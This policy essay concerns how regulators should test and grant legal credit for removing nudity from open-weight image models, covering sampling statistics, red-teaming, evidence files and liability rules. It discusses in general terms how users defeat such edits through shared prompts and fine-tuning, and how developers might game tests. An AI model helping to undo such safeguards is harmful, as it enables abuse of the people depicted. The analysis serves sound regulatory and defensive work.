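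A developer could mislead a regulator by leaving out bad results. If a model's true failure rate is 0.1 percent, a run of 3,000 tests shows no failures about 5 percent of the time. A developer who makes ten such runs has a 40 percent chance of getting at least one with no failures, and could publish only that one. The developer should therefore decide on the number of tests in advance and report every run.

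### Users who look for failures

The rule of three works when the tests are a random sample of what users will do. Hostile users instead search for prompts that still produce the removed content, then save and share them.

Suppose a model responds to 10,000 kinds of prompt, and one of them produces nudity half the time while the rest never do. The average failure rate is 0.005 percent, so a tester who samples 3,000 prompts at random has an 86 percent chance of finding nothing. Someone who knows the bad prompt has a 97 percent chance of producing nudity within five attempts. The tester could correctly report that the failure rate in average use is below 0.1 percent, but that bound would be almost useless for judging the risk of abuse.

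Regulators need two kinds of evidence. Random sampling estimates how often ordinary users will encounter the content, including those who never wanted it. Red-teaming measures how hard a skilled person has to work to find a failure. A red team should report how many people took part, how long they worked, what access they had and how many attempts they made before the first failure. Regulators can't convert a result like "four experts found nothing in two weeks" into a bound on the failure rate, because a fifth expert might succeed on the first day. But they would learn much more about determined users from that result than from another 3,000 random prompts.

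For an open-weight model, the red team needs the weights as well as a prompt box, since abusers will have them too.

### What an evidence file should contain

If the developer in the example release wants a regulator or host to rely on its edit, it should supply results that someone else can check. The file would need at least the following.

| Item | What the developer should record | What can go wrong without it |
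|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact file's fingerprint, with the code and settings used in the tests | The developer tests one version and releases another |
| Removal target | The body parts, ages and kinds of picture covered | "Nudity removed" could include or exclude swimwear |
| Prompt sets | The number and source of ordinary, indirect and hostile prompts, and of uploaded photographs | The tests repeat prompts that the developer used to train the edit |
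| Detector | Its threshold, and the share of failures it misses when people check its work | A weak detector makes a weak edit look good |
| Results | Every run, the number of failures and the upper bound | A single percentage hides small samples and bad runs |
| Further training | The failure rate after a stated kind and amount of fine-tuning, with the time and hardware | The edit disappears when someone trains the model on pictures of dogs |
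| Quality losses | Effects on ordinary pictures of women, men and children, and on medical and artistic uses | The developer removes far more than it claims |
| Independent tester | Who chose the prompts, who paid and who could publish the results | The developer marks its own work |
| Retest date | A fixed date, and the events that would bring it forward | An old result outlives new ways around the edit |

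Benchmarks disagree so much that the prompts and the detector matter as much as the score. The most informative result may be how the edit holds up after further training, since published results for similar edits range from almost no change to a sharp return of nudity. Training the model for 200 steps on harmless pictures shows whether a customer might undo the edit by accident. The developer should also report how long a tester took to restore adult nudity on purpose, even if the answer is embarrassing, because that time is relevant to the EU's test of significant technical modification.

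The UK plans to authorise AI developers themselves as testers, so an authorised tester isn't necessarily independent. Letting developers test makes sense while they are still improving a model, but their own tests shouldn't be the only evidence about the finished release. An outside tester should choose some of the prompts and keep them secret until the tests are over, so the developer can't tune the edit to pass. The developer may pay for the work but shouldn't be able to suppress the result.

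Some of the file should stay private. A list of prompts that defeat the edit would help a regulator, but abusers could use it too. The developer can publish the numbers and give the prompts only to the regulator and the tester.

Yearly retests would be too slow if someone published an effective way around the edit a month after the last test, so the developer should also retest after a credible report of misuse and whenever it releases a new version. If a version did poorly, hosts and companies would know to stop distributing or using it.

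### Existing standards and commitments

Some existing commitments cover parts of this file. In April 2024, companies including Stability AI, Civitai, Google and OpenAI adopted Safety by Design principles from Thorn, a US child-safety charity, and All Tech Is Human, a non-profit network. The companies promised to stress-test their models, within the law, for whether they can produce CSAM, and to evaluate models for child safety before releasing them. The principles are voluntary and don't set a number of tests, a maximum failure rate or an amount of further training, so a signatory could keep its promise without having figures that a regulator could compare with another company's.

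The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) considers how the UK could support a market of independent assessors. In April 2026, Singapore proposed a global standard for testing generative AI, according to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View 30 April 2026* (2026). A general standard could define who counts as an independent assessor and how to report a sample. It would need an annex on removal, because a standard written for chatbots or hosted services would probably not cover what happens after an outsider retrains the weights.

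## Full, partial or no legal credit

Even if an independent tester confirms that the developer in the example release removed nudity well, there is still the legal question of how much credit the developer should get. When a user makes a nude picture of the classmate with the altered version, the user and the modifier should in principle pay for the classmate's therapy, missed school and lawyers. But the user may be a teenager with no money and the modifier an anonymous account, so the classmate's compensation may depend on the rule for developers.

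### Four possible rules

A full safe harbour would protect any developer that runs a removal edit. The classmate would bear the loss unless the user or modifier could pay. Nearly every developer would edit its model, since the fastest edits take under a minute, but none would have a legal reason to choose a good method or test it. A developer could exploit the rule by running a weak edit and announcing it in one sentence.

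This problem already affects claims about filtered training data. Alibaba says in the technical report for its video model Wan 2.1 that it filtered inappropriate content from all the training data, but gives no details. When Kamachee and colleagues compared ten families of open video models on Civitai and a site that archives its models, Wan accounted for 62 percent of the search results for sexual models. Wan's quality may explain some of its popularity, and Alibaba may have filtered the data as it said, but outsiders can't tell how well the filtering worked.

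Under a second rule, the law would presume that a developer took due care for as long as its model passed stated tests. The classmate would bear the loss unless they could prove carelessness in another way, such as by showing that the developer had promoted the altered version. Developers would design their models to pass the tests and keep retesting them. They could game the rule by tuning the edit to known test prompts, though keeping the prompts secret would make this harder. They could also have a sister company release the unedited model, but this would not work if the law treated related companies as one developer.

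A third rule would make removal one factor among several. Arkansas's Act 827 of 2025, a law of this kind, lets the state attorney general sue the developer of an image generator used to make a deepfake if the developer lacked "reasonable safeguards". Either the developer or the classmate could bear the loss, and neither would know who until the case ended. Large companies would adopt several safeguards and document them all, partly to impress a court. Small developers might give up on releasing models, or ignore a standard they couldn't interpret.

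The fourth rule, no credit, could work in two opposite ways. If the law puts the whole duty on someone else, such as the platform that shows the picture, the developer pays nothing whether or not it edited the model. The classmate has no claim against the developer, and the developer has no legal reason to edit the model. If the developer is strictly liable, it pays for every case even if it edited the model. The classmate can then claim from the developer, and the developer still saves money each time the edit prevents a case. A developer could avoid paying by releasing the model through a company with no assets.

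This example uses invented numbers to compare the developer's incentives. Suppose a model released without removal would lead to 20 cases of abuse, each causing a $100,000 loss. A quick edit costs $1,000 and prevents two cases. A careful, tested edit costs $200,000 and prevents ten. Only the careful edit passes the stated tests, and a developer that fails them pays for every case. A court weighing all the factors excuses the developer 30 percent of the time after a quick edit and 80 percent after a careful one. The table gives the developer's expected cost.

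| Rule | No edit | Quick edit | Careful edit | Cheapest for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe harbour for any removal | $2,000,000 | $1,000 | $200,000 | Quick edit |
| Presumption while tests are passed | $2,000,000 | $1,801,000 | $200,000 | Careful edit |
| One factor among several | $2,000,000 | $1,261,000 | $400,000 | Careful edit |
| No credit, developer always liable | $2,000,000 | $1,801,000 | $1,200,000 | Careful edit, or no release |
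| No credit, developer never liable | $0 | $1,000 | $200,000 | No edit |

Under the safe harbour, the developer saves $199,000 by choosing the quick edit, which leaves eight more people harmed than the careful edit. The one-factor rule works only if courts can tell good edits from bad ones. If they excused the developer 80 percent of the time after either edit, the quick edit would cost $361,000 and become the cheaper choice. Strict liability also encourages the careful edit, but a developer that gives its model away may have no income to pay the $1 million for the ten remaining cases.

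### Who should answer for a modified model

AlgorithmWatch wants third parties who deliberately remove safeguards to bear the liability. *Addition to the AI Act*, by its policy staff Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026), argues that a provider shouldn't answer for every conceivable use of its product, because nobody can guarantee that users won't get around a safeguard. It adds that if someone builds an application on a model and removes the model's protections, the EU ban should apply to the new system.

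AlgorithmWatch wants safeguards both in the model and at the prompt, with continuous review, and isn't asking for a safe harbour for removal alone. It would exempt systems that people can bypass only with "considerable effort". An open-weight developer can't keep a prompt check running on someone else's computer, and 16 minutes of fine-tuning may not count as considerable effort. The developer in the example release might therefore not qualify for the exemption.

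European digital-rights groups similarly argue in EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026) that a developer shouldn't be liable simply because others can jailbreak, adapt or misuse a general-purpose system. They also fear that a broad ban will lead companies to filter too much, harming sex workers and restricting sexual-health information and research. Removing nudity from a model's weights could have the same effect, since the edit applies to illustrations for a health leaflet as well as to abusive images.

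Some supporters of open models add that closed models have this weakness too. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers removed safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it through the company's own service. The paper assigns product liability to those who deploy modified models, citing the EU's revised Product Liability Directive. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) gives a practical reason for such a rule, noting that someone who has the weights and changes them may be well placed to find and reduce the resulting risks. That is a good argument for holding a company responsible when it adapts a model for clients, but the third party in the example release wants the model to produce nudity, so their ability to reduce the risk doesn't help.

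It is difficult to make people who modify models pay compensation. Louk (2026), in *Deepfakes, Real Enforcement Challenges*, cites research that found more than 34,000 downloadable model variants intended to depict identifiable people, 96 percent of them targeting women. Louk, a deputy city attorney in San Francisco writing in a personal capacity, says the difficulty of tracing those responsible is one of the main obstacles to enforcement. The EU directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so a hobbyist who uploads an altered model may owe the classmate nothing under it.

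Legislators had a related reason for focusing on companies. According to Euronews (2026), the MEP Sergey Lagodinsky said that lawmakers couldn't enforce human behaviour and so were "going against the technology itself". Survivors' advocates want to go further. In *Mapping the Burden*, Harlan, Jo and Crockett (2026) call for accountability across the whole chain that makes and promotes NCII. They criticise the Take It Down Act for leaving unclear what the makers of AI tools owe if they don't host users' content. Their argument is persuasive from the classmate's position, because the right to sue a modifier who can't be traced is of little use.

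Kamachee and colleagues, who include a researcher from the open-model group EleutherAI, take a middle position. They conclude that developers foreseeably contribute to harm if they openly release capable video models without appropriate data curation or later safeguards. On that reasoning, a developer that took serious precautions should have a defence.

The White House's March 2026 AI framework recommends that states not hold developers liable for third parties' unlawful use of their models. The law firm Jenner & Block's *Takeaways from the White House’s Framework for Artificial Intelligence* compares the possible result to the legal shield for gun manufacturers. States could still enforce general child-protection laws. But if Congress adopted the shield without conditions, developers could use it whether or not they had removed any content from their models' weights.

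The proposal could also affect how states write their rules. Tran (2026), in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*, expects specific design duties to survive such a federal law more easily than duties to keep monitoring misuse and adapting safeguards. A developer could argue that the broader duties in effect punish it for what users do. By that reasoning, a state could safely require developers to remove nudity before release, but would face more legal risk by requiring them to keep up with new ways around the edit. States might then choose fixed technical rules, which go out of date fastest.

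A fair division of liability would depend on what the person who modified the model had to do. The developer can test its published file and how the model behaves after harmless fine-tuning, so it should answer for failures in both. Someone who deliberately retrains the model on sexual images should answer for the result. But if nobody can trace that person, the classmate would still receive no compensation. A legislator could cover such cases with a fund paid for by commercial developers and hosts, much as British motor insurers pay for victims of uninsured drivers.

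### Whether open release makes credit pointless

Critics of legal credit say it would reward a safeguard that anyone can undo once the weights are public. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) supports the technical part of this claim, saying that developers can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning onerous.

The IWF wants the law to require tests before release to ensure that AI systems "cannot be adapted" to generate CSAM. Removal alone would not meet that standard, and neither would any other known safeguard for an open model that can draw people. The aim is understandable, but making it a legal test would effectively ban most open image models. A legislator who wants such a ban should propose it openly and weigh what lawful users would lose.

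Kamachee and colleagues answer that an imperfect barrier can still change what many people do. They cite research on digital piracy, which found that removing links to pirated material from search results raised sales of legal copies by 11 to 14 percent, even though the pirated material was still online. The comparison is imperfect because someone who can't find a pirated film can buy it, but a fake nude of a classmate has no lawful substitute. The research also supports action by hosts and search engines more directly than editing weights.

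The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise says that many users will lack the skill or incentive to remove an open model's safeguards, although it raises concerns about highly motivated ones. The law could therefore credit an edit as protection against casual misuse of the published file, without excusing a developer that advertises it as a defence against organised offenders.

### Whether developers need credit to act

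Developers could reply that nobody will pay for a safeguard that earns no legal credit. A developer that removes content does seem to risk losing users to rivals that don't. Kamachee and colleagues quote online comments saying that users had abandoned Stable Diffusion 2.0 because it couldn't generate sexual content.

Developers who publish details also open themselves to criticism, because critics then have something to examine. Kamachee and colleagues asked the developers of all ten video models for more information and received one brief reply. Of the ten technical reports they read, only the one for Nvidia's Cosmos spent at least a paragraph on fine-tuning, unlearning or tamper resistance. Harlan and colleagues, writing from the survivors' perspective, similarly say that industry safeguards remain voluntary without legal incentives.

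Lawmakers can also encourage safeguards without granting immunity. A law that penalises developers for leaving out a reasonable safeguard gives them a reason to include it, and puts their less careful rivals under the same pressure. Governments can also use their buying power. Harlan and colleagues describe a bill, approved by a US Senate committee in May 2026, that would make intelligence agencies check AI models for safeguards against generating CSAM and NCII, and remove from national security systems any applications not shown to have them. This could influence companies that want government contracts, but it would have little effect on volunteers who publish models for hobbyists.

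The incentive argument is therefore a good reason to attach some legal consequence to removal, but not to prefer a full safe harbour, which leads to the quick edit in the worked example.

### The Online Safety Act as a precedent

The UK already has a conditional safe harbour for online services. Ofcom writes codes of practice under the Online Safety Act, and a company that follows them counts as having met the relevant safety duty. A speaker in Parallel Parliament's *Online Safety Act* (2025) explains that the company is then safe from regulatory penalty. Companies gain certainty, and Ofcom can concentrate on those that don't follow the codes.

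Child-protection groups want to abolish this protection. In a joint statement that the IWF (2026) sent to the government, they say it discourages companies from doing more than the codes require. A witness likewise told a UK parliamentary committee that the incentive is "to do exactly what you are told". Campaigners also feared that companies with stronger safeguards would cut them back to the minimum, a concern that Ofcom broadly dismissed, according to 5Rights Foundation's *Holes not fixed*.

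The codes can also fall behind new risks. A speaker quoted in Parallel Parliament's *Motion to Regret* (2025) objected that a company might find a new danger through its own risk assessment but have no immediate duty to address it, because the codes didn't cover it yet. A rule on removal could become outdated even faster. If a regulator had named Erased Stable Diffusion as the approved method in 2023, the rule would have been out of date by 2026, because adaptations of older methods to newer models worked poorly.

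A regulator can reduce this problem by specifying results instead of methods and revising the tests every year, but the comparison with the Online Safety Act still fails in several ways. The Act's codes cover many measures across a whole service, and removal is only one measure. Ofcom can easily check whether a site uses hash-matching, but removal can work to varying degrees. A developer can't update copies people have already downloaded, as a website could to meet next year's code. The Act's safe harbour also protects companies from Ofcom's penalties, but the classmate wants compensation.

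Two other proposed safe harbours are easier to defend because they protect the work of making models safer, whatever the finished model can do. Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* describes a Stanford proposal to let companies test their models for CSAM without fear of prosecution. OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) asks US states to protect good-faith detection, reporting, testing and development of child-protection technology, but not negligent or reckless conduct. A developer could argue that "child-protection technology" includes a careless edit to a model's weights, so legislators should state that the protection doesn't cover harm caused by the released model.

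In a foreword to OpenAI's proposal, the attorneys general of North Carolina and Utah write that effective protection needs several layers and that "static solutions are insufficient". Officials who enforce the law would therefore probably not welcome a permanent safe harbour for one technical control.

### Setting the threshold

Developers still need to know what would be enough to comply. Seck and Maier (2026), in *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*, accept that no safeguard can fully prevent NCII or CSAM. While the EU was negotiating its ban, they warned that providers might interpret "effectiveness" differently. They asked legislators to clarify the threshold and to make providers explain how their safeguards work, and how well, in enough detail for public-interest technologists to check. The final law requires "reasonable and adequate" safeguards but sets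 no measurable threshold.

EDRi and its partners partly blame the process. They say legislators rushed the ban into a package meant to simplify the AI Act without properly consulting the people most affected, when Article 112 of the Act already provided a yearly procedure for reviewing prohibited practices. AlgorithmWatch signed that paper, although it had welcomed the ban itself in April. Children's groups were more positive. 5Rights Foundation's *5Rights’ Coalition help secure EU ban on nudifying AI but gaps remain* calls it imperative to keep these tools off the European market.

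EDRi's criticism of the process is fair, and a slower procedure might have produced a clearer threshold. But more people would have been harmed in the meantime, and the Commission can add detail through guidelines faster than legislators can amend the law.

Of the four rules, the presumption tied to tests best meets Seck and Maier's request, provided outsiders can check the results and the tests include harmless fine-tuning. The presumption should cover only what the tests measure. A developer whose model passes a nudity test would still have to defend its handling of training data separately. A complainant could overturn the presumption with evidence that the developer knew of a serious flaw. Small developers would need a cheap public testing service, or the rule would favour companies that can pay for private tests.

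The regulator would also have to decide what happens when the tests become stricter. It could judge the original decision to release by the tests in force on that date, and each later month of official distribution by the tests in force that month. A developer whose model failed a new test would have to replace the file or stop offering it, because it would be too generous to let the developer keep distributing a file it knows no longer passes. The developer wouldn't become liable for copies people had downloaded while the model still passed, because it can't recall them and it would be unfair to judge their release by a test that didn't exist at the time.
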